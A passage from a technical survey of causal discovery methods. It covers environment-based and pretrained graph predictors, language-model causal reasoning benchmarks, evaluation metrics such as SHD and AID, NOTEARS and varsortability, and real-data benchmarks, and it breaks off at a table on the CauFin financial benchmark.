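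This conclusion assumes faithfulness, and that the pupils' behaviour did not cause the ban. Mooij and colleagues treat the second assumption as optional because it does not always hold. For example, a doctor examines a patient before choosing a treatment, so a context variable for the treatment depends on the patient's earlier measurements. They also treat as optional the assumption that the context and the measured variables have no hidden common cause.

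Randomisation does not always make that assumption safe. Mooij and colleagues describe an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide whether each plant gets sugar dissolved in water every day or nothing. If sugar is the only context variable, the method identifies it as a cause of growth. If water is also a context variable, the data show only that sugar, water or both affect growth. Natural environments usually differ in more complicated ways.

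The direction of an arrow may also differ between contexts. A car's engine drives the wheels when the car goes uphill, but the wheels can drive the engine when it goes downhill. A single graph for both contexts needs a loop, which many discovery algorithms do not allow.

Other methods use changes with unknown targets without testing for conditional independence. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes backShift, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and others published in 2015. It assumes a linear system in which the environments add random shifts to some variables but leave the coefficients and the original noise unchanged. Subtracting the covariances in one environment from those in another cancels the original noise, and if the shifts vary enough, the remaining differences determine the coefficients. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026),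 which analyses social surveys, gives each mechanism its own probability of changing from one environment to the next.

Finding out which mechanisms changed is often harder than finding the graph. *MetaCaDI* (2025) compares five methods on environments that also differ in the amount of noise:

| Method | Expected number of wrong edges | Score for finding the changed mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCaDI | 8.8 | 0.59 |
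| UT-IGSP | 12.0 | 0.65 |
| JCI-PC (joint causal inference with PC) | 38.5 | 0.55 |
| BaCaDI | 138.6 | 0.46 |
| DCDI-G | 367.7 | 0.50 |

The score is the probability that a method ranks a changed mechanism above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. No method scored above 0.58 when the mechanisms themselves drifted slightly between environments. The comparison comes from MetaCaDI's inventors, but their own method also did poorly at this part of the task.

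### Counting the mechanisms that change

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that only a few mechanisms change between environments. If all of them changed, comparing environments would reveal nothing about causes. With two variables, a change to only one mechanism is enough to determine the causal direction. In the first section's numerical example, such a change altered both factors of the reversed model. Perry and colleagues prove that this always happens if faithfulness holds and there is no hidden confounder, so the correct direction is the one in which only one factor differs. The proof does not depend on the form of the equations, so it also covers linear relations with normal noise, where the methods for a single dataset fail.

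For larger graphs, Perry and colleagues propose the Mechanism Shift Score, which counts how many of a graph's factors differ between each pair of environments and adds up the counts. The best graph has the lowest total. Suppose X causes Y, P(X) changes between environments 1 and 2, and P(Y | X) changes between 2 and 3. The correct graph scores 1 for each of these pairs and 2 for environments 1 and 3, totaling 4. The reversed graph scores 2 for every pair, totaling 6.

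Pooling the three environments would hide this difference. Both mechanisms vary somewhere in the pooled data, so the context would have an arrow to each variable, and conditional independence would not reveal the direction. Perry and colleagues prove that the correct graph always has the lowest score, though other graphs may tie with it. With enough environments that differ sparsely, it is very likely to be the only graph with that score.

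The hypothesis is plausible when each environment differs because of one event, such as a new thermometer. It is less plausible for two hospitals that differ in their patients, staff, equipment and record-keeping. The score also depends on reliable tests of whether a conditional distribution has changed, and Patel's results show that such tests can be hard to calibrate.

### Does the correct direction adapt faster?

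Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed a way to use sparse changes without testing for them. They train one model for each causal direction, train both further on a few examples from a changed environment, and prefer the model that adapts faster.

Suppose A and B can each take 10 values, and A causes B. One model stores P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stores P(B) and P(A | B). Both fit the original data equally well. If only P(A) changes, the correct model has to relearn just the 9 free parameters of P(A), while the reversed model has to relearn all 99 of its parameters because both its tables have changed. In 10,000 simulated runs, the correct model typically adapted faster. The difference was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and eventually both models fitted the new data equally well. Bengio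 and colleagues used this difference to learn the causal direction. Their learner stores a probability that A causes B and adjusts it towards whichever model did better while adapting.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that counting parameters does not fully explain the result. The usual bounds on how fast such training converges depend on the distance between the old parameter values and the best new ones, not on the number of parameters. When the cause changes, the squared distance is at least K times larger for the reversed model, where K is the number of values each variable can take. But when an intervention sets the effect without regard to its cause, the reversed model can be closer to its new values. In simulations of this case with K = 20 and tables drawn uniformly at random, the reversed model adapted faster.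 The correct model was still faster on average when the cause and the effect were changed equally often.

That way of drawing the tables also favours the method, because it tends to make the effect's distribution more even than the cause's. The direction is therefore identifiable from the original data alone. When Le Priol and colleagues drew the tables in a way that removes this clue, the correct model had only a slight advantage after a change to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after a change to the effect.

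Adaptation speed is an indirect measure of how many mechanisms have changed, and it can favor the wrong causal direction even when counting the changes directly would identify the right one. If an intervention sets the effect, one factor of the correct model changes, while both factors of the reversed model generally do, yet the reversed model can still adapt faster. The speed advantage of causal models may also be small in larger systems. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models, although they overfitted less.

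## Pretrained models that predict causal graphs

The methods described so far start from scratch on each dataset, and a researcher has to choose their assumptions. In amortised causal discovery, researchers write a program that generates artificial causal systems, train one neural network to predict the graph behind each system's data, and then apply the same network to real data. The approach is called "amortised" because the heavy computation of a single training run is spread across all later datasets.

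### Learning from invented systems

Training repeats a cycle:

1. A program called the generator draws a random causal graph, say on 20 variables, with a random equation and noise distribution for each variable.
2. It runs the equations to produce a table with one column per variable and a few hundred rows. It may then delete some columns, which turns those variables into hidden causes.
3. The network receives the table and returns a probability for each of the 380 possible arrows.
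4. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the true graph, which the generator recorded, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

After millions of tables, the network can process a new one in a single pass, without searching over graphs.

The best answer a network can learn for an arrow is its frequency among all the generated systems that would produce the same table. For a table X, a graph G and a choice of equations and noise M, this means weighting each graph by

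P(G | X) ∝ P(G) · Σ P(X | G, M) · P(M | G),

where the sum runs over every M the generator can produce. The generator fixes P(G) and P(M | G), so it plays the part that explicit assumptions play in other methods.

Suppose a generator produced model 1 from the first section, where X causes Y, nine times as often as model 2, where Y causes X. The two models have the same joint distribution, so the best possible network would give X → Y a probability of 0.9 for any table from either model, however many rows it had. That figure would come entirely from the generator's proportions. Likewise, the network's answer for the thermometer outside the ice-cream shop would depend on how often the generator leaves a cause out of the table but includes a near-perfect measurement of it.

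Generators can also leave accidental clues about causal direction. If causes always come before their effects in the table, a network can infer the direction from the column order. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) therefore shuffles the columns. In many simulations, variances also grow along the arrows, because each effect adds its own noise to the variation from its causes. This clue depends on the units, so FoundCause rescales every column. But one of its input statistics still uses the original units, so switching from metres to centimetres could change its answer.

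A broad generator does not remove the limits on identifiability. Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *CDFM* that, with unlimited data, the weighting above favours the true graph if no other graph can produce the same distribution with any equations in the generator's range. A wider range covers more real systems but makes this condition harder to meet. Their generator does not meet it because it includes linear equations with normal noise.

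To test the limit directly, Qiao and colleagues also trained a copy of their network further on pairs with Y = X + bX³ + noise, using 100 to 500 rows per table. With b = 0 and normal noise, the copy got the causal direction right about half the time, as the theory requires. When the absolute value of b was at least 0.1, it was right 97% to 100% of the time. The copy was trained on exactly this kind of pair, so the released network may not be as well calibrated on other data.

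Klippert and colleagues point out that these networks have no formal guarantees. A predicted probability also doesn't show when the model is wrong, whereas LOSCAR's independence tests can do so by rejecting both directions.

### From pairs to whole graphs

The approach began with models that predict which of two variables causes the other. In 2015, David Lopez-Paz and others published RCC, which condenses each sample of a pair into a list of numbers and trains a classifier on samples with known directions. AVICI, which Lars Lorch and others published in 2022, predicts whole graphs. It reads the data table with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and returns a probability for each arrow. Among later models, SEA runs a classical algorithm on small subsets of the variables and trains a network to combine the results. Arrow predicts which variables are linked and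 puts them in order, so its graphs cannot contain loops.

Qiao and colleagues trained their network, CDFM, on synthetic tables with 2 to 100 variables and 50 to 4,096 rows. The tables include linear and curved relations, categorical variables, measurement error and many noise distributions, and 15% of the training batches have hidden common causes. CDFM also learns to fill in missing entries. It gives less weight to variables that it predicts are unlikely to be causes, so a more accurate graph should improve the filled-in values.

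On simulated data from 15 families of mechanisms, CDFM's F1 score rose from 0.55 with 500 rows to 0.59 with 4,000, while PC, the best of the other methods, rose from 0.47 to 0.53. F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect score is 1. The test favours CDFM because it was trained on largely the same families. Even so, a version of LiNGAM scored higher on linear systems, at 0.76 to CDFM's 0.67. A specialised method can still be more accurate where its assumptions hold, provided the researcher knows that they do.

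### Inside FoundCause

FoundCause has about 139 million parameters. It trained on tables with 2 to 50 variables and 100 to 599 rows, and saw nearly four million different systems over 300 rounds of training. Its main parts are these:

- **Attention over variables and samples.** Attention lets each entry in the table collect information from other entries, with weights that the network computes. FoundCause alternates between the two directions 16 times. Attention along a row picks up how the variables depend on one another, and attention down a column picks up the shape of one variable's distribution, such as a long tail. The network then condenses each column into a single vector.
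- **Pairwise statistics.** For every pair of variables, a fixed program computes 45 numbers, including correlations, partial correlations, signs of colliders and several of the asymmetries that two-variable methods use. These numbers influence the attention weights and also feed directly into the final prediction.
- **Existence and direction.** One part of the network judges whether two variables are linked, using mainly quantities that stay the same when the variables swap places. Another judges the direction from quantities that change sign, such as the difference between the two vectors. FoundCause combines the two judgements, then revises each pair three times in the light of every possible third variable, since chains and colliders involve three.
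- **Hidden common causes.** The network keeps eight candidate hidden causes and estimates the probability that each one affects each variable. Suppose one candidate affects X with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.5, and another affects them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. The chance that at least one affects both is 1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.3) = 0.58. FoundCause adjusts this figure using the pairwise statistics.

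Blöbaum and colleagues removed one component of FoundCause at a time and retrained the network. Without the pairwise statistics, its average F1 on 14 benchmark datasets fell from 0.531 to 0.169. A crude rule that links any two variables with a correlation above 0.3 scored 0.304. Much of FoundCause's accuracy therefore seems to come from weighing evidence that statisticians already knew how to measure. Removing only the direction-sensitive statistics lowered the score slightly, to 0.506.

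Removing the hidden-cause module raised F1 to 0.571. The module also did poorly at identifying pairs of variables with a hidden common cause. On simulations from the training generator, its F1 for this task was 0.30, against 0.20 for FCI. When the researchers hid a random 15% of the variables in each benchmark dataset, the module scored 0.09 and FCI scored 0.06.

### What the benchmark scores mean

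The 14 datasets have 8 to 46 variables. Some are simulations from published networks, such as one for diagnosing lung disease, and others are real measurements, including proteins in immune cells and response times in a web shop's software. Blöbaum and colleagues used the same FoundCause model on all of them without retraining. They scored the graphs by F1 and by structural Hamming distance (SHD) divided by the number of variables. SHD is the number of missing, extra or reversed arrows.

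| Method | SHD per variable (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.875 | 0.531 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.956 | 0.495 |
| AVICI (pretrained) | 1.003 | 0.407 |
| PC, at the 1% level | 1.309 | 0.449 |
| A graph with no arrows | about 1.35 | 0 |
| GRaSP (searches over orderings) | 1.380 | 0.516 |
| GES | 1.414 | 0.505 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 1.581 | 0.469 |

An SHD of 0.875 per variable means about 17 or 18 errors in a graph of 20 variables. A graph of that size with no arrows would average about 27, so FoundCause makes about a third fewer errors than an empty graph, while several methods make more. SHD favours methods that predict few arrows, which helps AVICI despite its low F1. It also counts every undirected edge as an error, even when the data cannot determine the direction, which puts PC, GES and GRaSP at a disadvantage.

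FoundCause's F1 is about what a method would score if it found 53% of the true arrows and 53% of the arrows it predicted were correct. Its lead of 0.015 over GRaSP is too small to mean much. FoundCause and GRaSP each had the highest F1 on three datasets, and several of the 14 datasets are variants of one another. FoundCause's scores ranged from 0.89 on a simulated intensive-care network to 0.08 on one set of protein measurements, where it found 9 of the 17 links but got the direction of only one right.

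FoundCause chose the right direction for 78 of the 102 Tübingen pairs, or 76.5%. When the pairs were weighted by their official weights, its accuracy was 68.4%, slightly below two specialised methods, at 68.9% and 69.8%. Blöbaum and colleagues kept the pairs out of training, but they altered 35% of the two-variable training tables to resemble them, in ways that treat the cause and the effect differently. Results also depend on the test protocol. CDFM's weighted accuracy was 57.4% in this comparison but 67.1% in the test by Qiao and colleagues, who used 95 of the pairs.

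*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by the makers of the rival model TabCausal, reported more favourable results for FoundCause. It tested 18 methods on 1,200 artificial systems, of which 1,000 are random, 100 represent everyday processes such as sheltering from wildfire smoke, and 100 use scientific formulas. With observational data alone, FoundCause had the highest F1 on all three groups, at 0.62, 0.63 and 0.52, while the best rival scores were 0.50, 0.55 and 0.47. AVICI scored 0.32, 0.28 and 0.33, not far above the 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 of a control that orders the variables randomly and runs regressions.

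Li and colleagues warn that a pretrained model can score well simply because the test systems resemble its training systems. A public benchmark can also end up in the training data of later models, so the researchers have held back half of their systems for future tests.

### Asking a language model

A language model can judge causal direction from variable names, without any measurements. Given the names "altitude" and "temperature", it can use what its training text says about why mountains are cold. It can't apply that knowledge if the columns are renamed A and B. Renaming does not affect FoundCause, because it never receives the names.

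The two sources of information can complement each other, as with the mouse family, where only general knowledge could settle the directions that the data left open. But published knowledge contains little about relations that nobody has studied, and it may be wrong. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models were good at choosing the direction between two variables but struggled to tell a causal link from a correlation.

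Extracting causal claims from text is a separate skill, and smaller models are poor at it. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. The best score was 49.6% for detecting whether a passage states a causal link and 47.1%, from a different model, for identifying the cause and the effect. Scores fell when the link was implicit or spread over several sentences.

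Language models may recall benchmark answers they could not have worked out, which makes their causal reasoning hard to measure. The answers to the Tübingen pairs are public, and the standard test networks appear in many papers and software packages. Renaming the variables would prevent recall, but it would also stop a model from using the general knowledge that makes it useful. Newly written scenarios are a fairer test, although Li and colleagues do not assume that the knowledge behind their scenarios is new to every model.

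### Reasoning from stated correlations

Corr2Cause, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and others published in 2024, avoids the problem by testing only deduction. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim. For example, a question might state that A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other. The claim that A directly causes C is then valid, because under faithfulness only the collider A → C ← B fits. If A and B were instead correlated, but independent given C, the claim would be invalid, because the arrow between A and C could point either way.

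The benchmark's makers generated more than 200,000 such questions by enumerating the possible graphs, grouping them into Markov equivalence classes, and marking a claim as valid only if it holds in every graph in the class (*Causality for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) describes this as a shift in focus from recalling commonsense causal facts to reasoning from statistical evidence.

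Only about 15% of the claims are valid, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 85% of the time. Researchers therefore report F1 for the valid claims. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) give a score of 0.20 for random guessing and 0.29 for GPT-4. Some models trained on the benchmark's questions scored far higher, but one fell from 0.95 to 0.55 when the questions were reworded, and a version of GPT-3 fell from 0.86 to 0.47 when the variables were renamed.

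Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better without any such training. When Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave them a prompt outlining the PC algorithm, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65. The scores rose to 0.84 and 0.80 when the researchers split the task into four prompts: find the skeleton, find the colliders, orient the remaining edges, and judge the claim. A small program passed each answer to the next prompt. Since the prompts supply the method, these scores measure how reliably a model carries out a known procedure, which an ordinary program could do without error.

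Researchers have tested newer models more broadly. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses questions generated in the style of CLadder, a benchmark that covers effect sizes, collider bias and what would have happened to an individual under different circumstances. GPT-5.4 answered 78.8% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 81.4%. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests models as data-analysis agents, a GPT-6 model had a pass rate of 96.1%, compared with 73% to 79% for the next three models.

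### Combining judgement with data

The simplest way to combine a language model with a search for a causal graph is to ask the model for background knowledge and use it to restrict the search. Tench and Demeester recommend asking about causal order, meaning which of two variables could affect the other. Whether the effect is direct is harder to judge from the pair alone, because it depends on which other variables are in the graph. As the section on conditional independence explained, knowing the order turns the search into a series of tests.

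Tench and Demeester's own method consults an expert, either a person or a language model, only where algorithms disagree. Eight discovery algorithms analyse the same data, and each votes on every possible link. The method accepts a link that more than half of them find. If fewer do, but still more than a set minimum, it asks the expert whether the link is plausible. It settles directions the same way, accepting a clear majority and otherwise asking the expert. It doesn't allow links that would close a loop, and once the expert has answered a fixed number of questions, it follows the majority.

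The tests covered seven networks at four sample sizes. On clean data, the method's F1 was significantly higher than each single algorithm's in 69% to 96% of settings. It also beat an existing voting method that uses no expert in 27 of 28 settings. The gain over PC came from finding more arrows, since the method's precision was significantly better than PC's in only one of 26 settings.

These gains came from a simulated expert that looks up the true graph and gives the right answer a fixed share of the time. Tench and Demeester found that an expert has to do better than chance to be worth consulting. The simulated expert errs at random, but a language model is likely to repeat the mistakes in its training text, so its errors may be concentrated on questions where published opinion is wrong.

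## How well the methods recover known causal structure

Researchers score a learned graph by comparing it with the true one. In most fields where causal discovery would be useful, nobody knows the true graph, so they test the methods on systems where the true graph is known, or where enough is known to catch some mistakes.

### Where the true graph comes from

In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations and so knows every causal arrow. Simulations are easy to produce, and the researcher can vary one feature at a time, such as the number of arrows or the shape of the noise. But the researcher also decides which assumptions hold. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* that many simulations use exactly the type of equation that the tested method assumes. They also describe "pseudo-real" data, which come from simulators built on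 knowledge of a subject or from models fitted to real measurements. Some of these simulators include loops, hidden confounders and missing values, while others satisfy all the usual assumptions.

Engineers can build a physical device whose parts affect one another in known ways and check each causal link by experiment. Its measurements contain real sensor noise, but the device is simpler and better isolated than a hospital or an economy.

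Biologists can switch off one gene at a time and see which others respond, as in the yeast experiments, but they cannot tell from this alone which effects act through a third gene.

Experts can also label the arrows they consider plausible. This works for almost any subject, including those where experiments are impossible, but a method whose results differ from the labels may be right.

### Two ways of counting mistakes

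The structural Hamming distance (SHD), which the previous section used to compare pretrained models, counts every missing, extra or reversed arrow equally, although some of these errors matter much more than others for estimating causal effects.

Estimating the effect of X on Y usually requires an adjustment set, a group of variables that removes confounding when held fixed. The ancestor adjustment identification distance (AID), which Leonard Henckel and others introduced in 2024, measures how often a learned graph would lead a researcher to choose an invalid one. For each ordered pair (X, Y), it checks whether X's ancestors in the learned graph are a valid adjustment set in the true graph. If Y is one of those ancestors, the learned graph implies that X has no effect on Y, and the pair counts as a mistake if X does affect Y in the true graph.

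Suppose the true graph is the chain A → B → C → D, which has 12 ordered pairs:

| Learned graph | SHD | AID |
|---|---|---|
| A ← B → C → D | 1 | 4 |
| The true chain plus A → C, A → D and B → D | 3 | 0 |
| No arrows | 3 | 6 |

The graph with one reversed arrow has the best SHD, but it leads to wrong conclusions about the effect of A on every other variable and the effect of B on A. For example, B is a common cause of A and D in that graph, so a researcher would hold B fixed when estimating the effect of A on D. The estimate would be zero, because A actually affects D only through B. The three extra arrows in the second graph don't cause such errors, because they all point from earlier to later variables in the true chain.

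Kugler and colleagues note that AID is zero whenever the learned graph respects the true causal order. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can therefore have a perfect AID without showing which effects are direct. The older structural intervention distance (SID) is similar but uses direct causes instead of ancestors.

### NOTEARS

Searching over graphs is slow because they are so numerous and a candidate may not contain loops. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a smooth minimisation problem that standard numerical software can handle. Their method, NOTEARS, represents the graph as a table of numbers W, in which the entry w in row i and column j is the linear effect of variable i on variable j. It minimises

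(1/2n) · ‖X − XW‖² + λ · Σ|w|,

where X is the data table with n rows. The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its causes, and the second charges for arrows so that weak ones shrink to zero. Without a further condition, the best W would simply predict every variable from all the others, with loops everywhere. NOTEARS therefore requires that

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0,

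where d is the number of variables and W ∘ W is the table with each entry squared, so that positive and negative effects cannot cancel. The constraint works as follows:

1. The exponential of a table M is the sum I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …, where I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. The diagonal of Mᵏ records every route of k arrows that leads from a variable back to itself, weighted by the squared effects along the way.
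3. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal. If the graph has no loops, only I contributes, so the trace is d and h is zero.
4. Any loop adds something positive, so h is above zero.

For two variables, with an effect a from X to Y and b from Y to X, the formula reduces to h = 2 cosh(ab) − 2. This is about 1.09 if a and b are both 1, about 0.01 if a is 1 and b is 0.1, and zero only if a or b is zero. Because h changes smoothly, the software can use its slope to work out which weights to reduce. NOTEARS repeats the minimisation with a growing penalty on h, typically fewer than ten times, and then deletes the weights below a threshold. Zheng and colleagues implemented the method in about 50 lines of code.

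In the original paper's simulations, with 10 to 100 variables, NOTEARS did better than a fast version of GES, especially on dense graphs. It also inspired many successors. But it recovered the directions of arrows well even when the relations were linear and the noise was normal. Observational data generally can't distinguish equivalent graphs in that case, so something in the simulated data must have indicated the directions.

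### Sorting variables by variance

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that variance can reveal the causal order in simulated data. If B = wA + noise, the variance of B is w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of the noise. Researchers usually drew the size of w uniformly between 0.5 and 2, so it was above 1 two-thirds of the time, which gave B a higher variance than A even before the noise was added. Variance therefore tends to grow along a causal chain.

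A method that minimises squared error favours arrows from low-variance variables to high-variance ones. Suppose A has variance 1 and B = A + noise, with noise of variance 1. The graph A → B leaves a total unexplained variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and B → A leaves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the method correctly chooses A → B. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance to 100 and changes the totals to 101 for A → B and 52 for B → A, so the method reverses the arrow.

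Reisach and colleagues measured how well variance reveals causal order using varsortability, the share of directed paths on which the last variable has a higher variance than the first. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the order. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in their linear simulations, which followed common practice, and above 0.71 in common nonlinear simulations.

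They also wrote a deliberately naive program, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, keeping only the useful predictors. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a similar method. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and sortnregress both did far worse. This undermines the evidence that NOTEARS can recover causal directions, but it does not affect the constraint itself, which works with other ways of scoring a graph.

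Rescaling the variables does not remove every clue to causal direction. In a chain of four variables where the first has variance 1 and each later one is the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Rescaling doesn't change these correlations, so they still grow in the causal direction. Reisach and colleagues used this pattern to orient simulated chains more accurately than chance.

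Whether variance is a legitimate source of information about causal direction depends on how often real causes vary less than their effects. Reisach and colleagues give a counterexample in which cause and effect have the same units. A darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target, but the dart's distance from the target may vary much less than the player's distance from the board. Kugler and colleagues respond that some evidence suggests causes do vary less than their effects in certain real data, and that removing this pattern from simulations has a drawback. One proposed simulator rescales each variable as it generates the data, which brings the models closer to violating faithfulness and so puts other methods at a disadvantage.

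### Winning on random graphs and losing on chains

Kugler and colleagues show how much a ranking of methods can depend on the simulated graphs. They compared FLOP, which searches over orderings of the variables, with DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM that does not depend on the variables' units. The simulated data had 50 variables, 1,000 cases, linear relations and non-normal noise. DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held, so in principle it could recover every arrow. FLOP can recover only the equivalence class, and the researchers had it pick a graph from that class at random.

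On randomly drawn graphs, FLOP had a lower structural Hamming distance (SHD) than DirectLiNGAM. Such graphs contain many colliders, so their equivalence classes are small and FLOP has to choose few edge directions at random. These choices added less to FLOP's SHD than estimation errors added to DirectLiNGAM's.

On chains without colliders, DirectLiNGAM won. FLOP found the right links, but it had no information about their directions.

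Graph density and the noise distribution also affected the results. FLOP got worse quickly as the random graphs became denser, because the true graph no longer had the best score, while DirectLiNGAM stayed fairly stable. DirectLiNGAM failed as the noise approached a normal distribution, but FLOP was unaffected. A researcher choosing between them would therefore need to know roughly how dense the graph is and what the noise looks like, but the graph's density is part of what the method is supposed to find out.

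### The protein-signalling data

In 2005 Sachs and others published measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids, a type of fat molecule, in human immune cells. They measured each cell separately, which gave them thousands of cases instead of dozens, and exposed groups of cells to different chemical conditions. They also compiled a consensus network from the biological literature, which later researchers could compare with the networks their methods inferred from the data.

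The correct graph is disputed. Brouillard and colleagues report that the network used as the true graph differs from study to study and is not fully consistent with the original. In particular, researchers often leave out its feedback loops because their methods do not allow them. The lowest reported structural Hamming distance (SHD) has settled at around 12, and it is unclear how many of those 12 errors come from the methods and how many from the network.

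Zheng and colleagues used a version of the protein network with 20 arrows. NOTEARS predicted 16 arrows and the fast version of GES predicted 17. Both had a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 22, worse than the 20 that a graph with no arrows would have scored. Simulation results had not suggested that the methods would do this poorly. Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57 in the protein data, close to 0.5, the value at which the variables' variances give no information about their causal order. None of the methods they compared was consistently better than the others.

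### The light tunnel

*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two devices built to produce real data whose causal structure is more reliably known. One is a wind tunnel with fans, barometers and a hatch. The other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source at one end and two polarising filters that motors can rotate. Sensors measure the light before, between and after the filters, and the angle between the filters determines how much light gets through. A computer sets the controls and records the results, up to millions of times a day.

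Gamella and colleagues worked out the graphs from physics and experiments on the components, then checked them with further randomised experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that setting X changes later measurements of Y. A missing arrow is weaker evidence, because an effect may be too small for the experiments to detect. Some confounders are also hidden, such as changes in outside air pressure, which affect all the barometers at once.

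In the first tests, GES and UT-IGSP, a method that also uses interventions, found the strong linear effects of the light source but had trouble with the nonlinear effects of the filter angles and the weak effects of some small lamps. In the wind tunnel, PCMCI+, a version of PC for time series, did about as well as random guessing, even though the data suited its assumptions.

In October 2026 Klippert and colleagues tested newer methods on 10,000 measurements of 20 light-tunnel variables, whose graph has 39 arrows:

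| Method | F1 (higher is better) | SHD (lower is better) | SID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.727 | 18 | 26 |
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.687 | 21 | 23 |
| A graph with no arrows | 0 | 39 | – |
| LOSCAR | 0.430 | 45 | 49 |
| CAM | 0.213 | 59 | 158 |
| LiNGAM | 0.068 | 82 | 142 |

The pretrained models made fewer than half as many mistakes as LOSCAR, the best of the other methods. CDFM had the better SHD and FoundCause the better SID, which is consistent with FoundCause making no errors in the causal order and CDFM making one. No method without pretraining had a lower SHD than an empty graph, but LOSCAR's graph would still be useful for estimating many effects, since its SID was 49 out of 380 pairs.

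This is the strongest result for pretrained models on a real system, but Klippert and colleagues caution that the comparison is difficult because the way the light tunnel produces its data is known. Its design, graph and data have been public since 2024, so developers could have included similar systems in the training data, deliberately or by following common examples. The tunnel is also easier than most real subjects because its controls do not respond to hidden influences the way doctors' decisions respond to patients' symptoms. On the protein data, Klippert and colleagues found that the pretrained models did worse than the other methods, but they treat this result with caution too because the network is disputed.

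### Switching genes off

Biologists can now switch off hundreds of genes, each in a different group of cells, and measure the activity of thousands of genes in every cell. CausalBench, a benchmark by Mathieu Chevalley and others, uses more than 200,000 such measurements from two human cell lines. Since nobody knows the full causal graph, it checks predictions against the experiments. For each predicted arrow from gene A to gene B, one score measures how far the distribution of B's activity shifts when A is switched off. Another, the false omission rate, is the share of pairs without a predicted link in which switching off one gene changes the other's activity.

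Methods that use the interventions did not do significantly better on these data than methods that use only undisturbed cells, according to *Livestock Multi‐Omics Integration*, although in theory they should and in simulations they do. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) reports that the established causal methods also performed worse than simpler approaches developed for the benchmark. One of the best was Mean Difference, which only computes how much the average activity of gene B changes when gene A is switched off. The benchmark favours this approach because its scores reward any effect of A on B, including effects that pass through other genes. Even so, causal methods should be able to find pairs with strong effects.

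Sprengel and Velten looked for the cause of the gap by testing six methods on simulated and real cells. In their simplest simulation, with 10 genes and 5 arrows, they switched off every gene in turn and did not add measurement noise. They scored the methods with a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AVICI (pretrained) | 0.92 |
| DCDI (a neural successor to NOTEARS) | 0.90 |
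| Mean Difference | 0.80 |
| GIES (a version of GES for interventions) | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 (ignores the interventions) | 0.53 |

The causal methods did well here, but only under good conditions. AVICI and DCDI needed thousands of cells to be competitive. With 40 genes, GIES's score fell to 0.30, and DCDI could not finish within 48 hours with more than 50 genes.

Sprengel and Velten tested the methods on real data from skin-cancer cells, mostly using sets of 40 genes. Performance was unreliable, and they blame noise in the measurements, natural variation between cells and the methods' difficulty with large networks. Real gene regulation also contains feedback loops, which GIES and DCDI cannot represent. Brouillard and colleagues note that a gene may remain partly active after an attempt to switch it off, and researchers seldom check. More experiments may help. *In silico biological discovery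 with large perturbation models* reports that some of the best methods from a CausalBench contest had a lower false omission rate when they also used a model's predicted results for experiments that nobody had run.

### Company filings and financial results

Most businesses and hospitals have data quite unlike the light tunnel's, with many cases, a short record for each, rare events of interest and some extreme values. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) introduces CauFin, a benchmark built from data of this kind. It covers 2,901 American public companies over 31 quarters. The possible causes are 71 types of corporate action that the companies reported to the financial regulator, such as a change of management or a plan to close part of the business. The possible effects are 11 items from their accounts, such as revenue and current assets.

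Three annotators judged whether each action affects each item directly, through some accounting mechanism, without seeing the data. They labelled 222 pairs as direct, 429 as not direct and 130 as uncertain, and the benchmark leaves out the uncertain ones. The main score is the probability that a method ranks a direct pair above a pair that is not direct for the same action, so 0.5 is chance. Jonnalagedda and colleagues chose each method's settings using the labels, except that two methods were too slow to tune fully. The scores are therefore optimistic:

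| Method | Comparing items for the same action | Gain over shifted data | Comparing actions for the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
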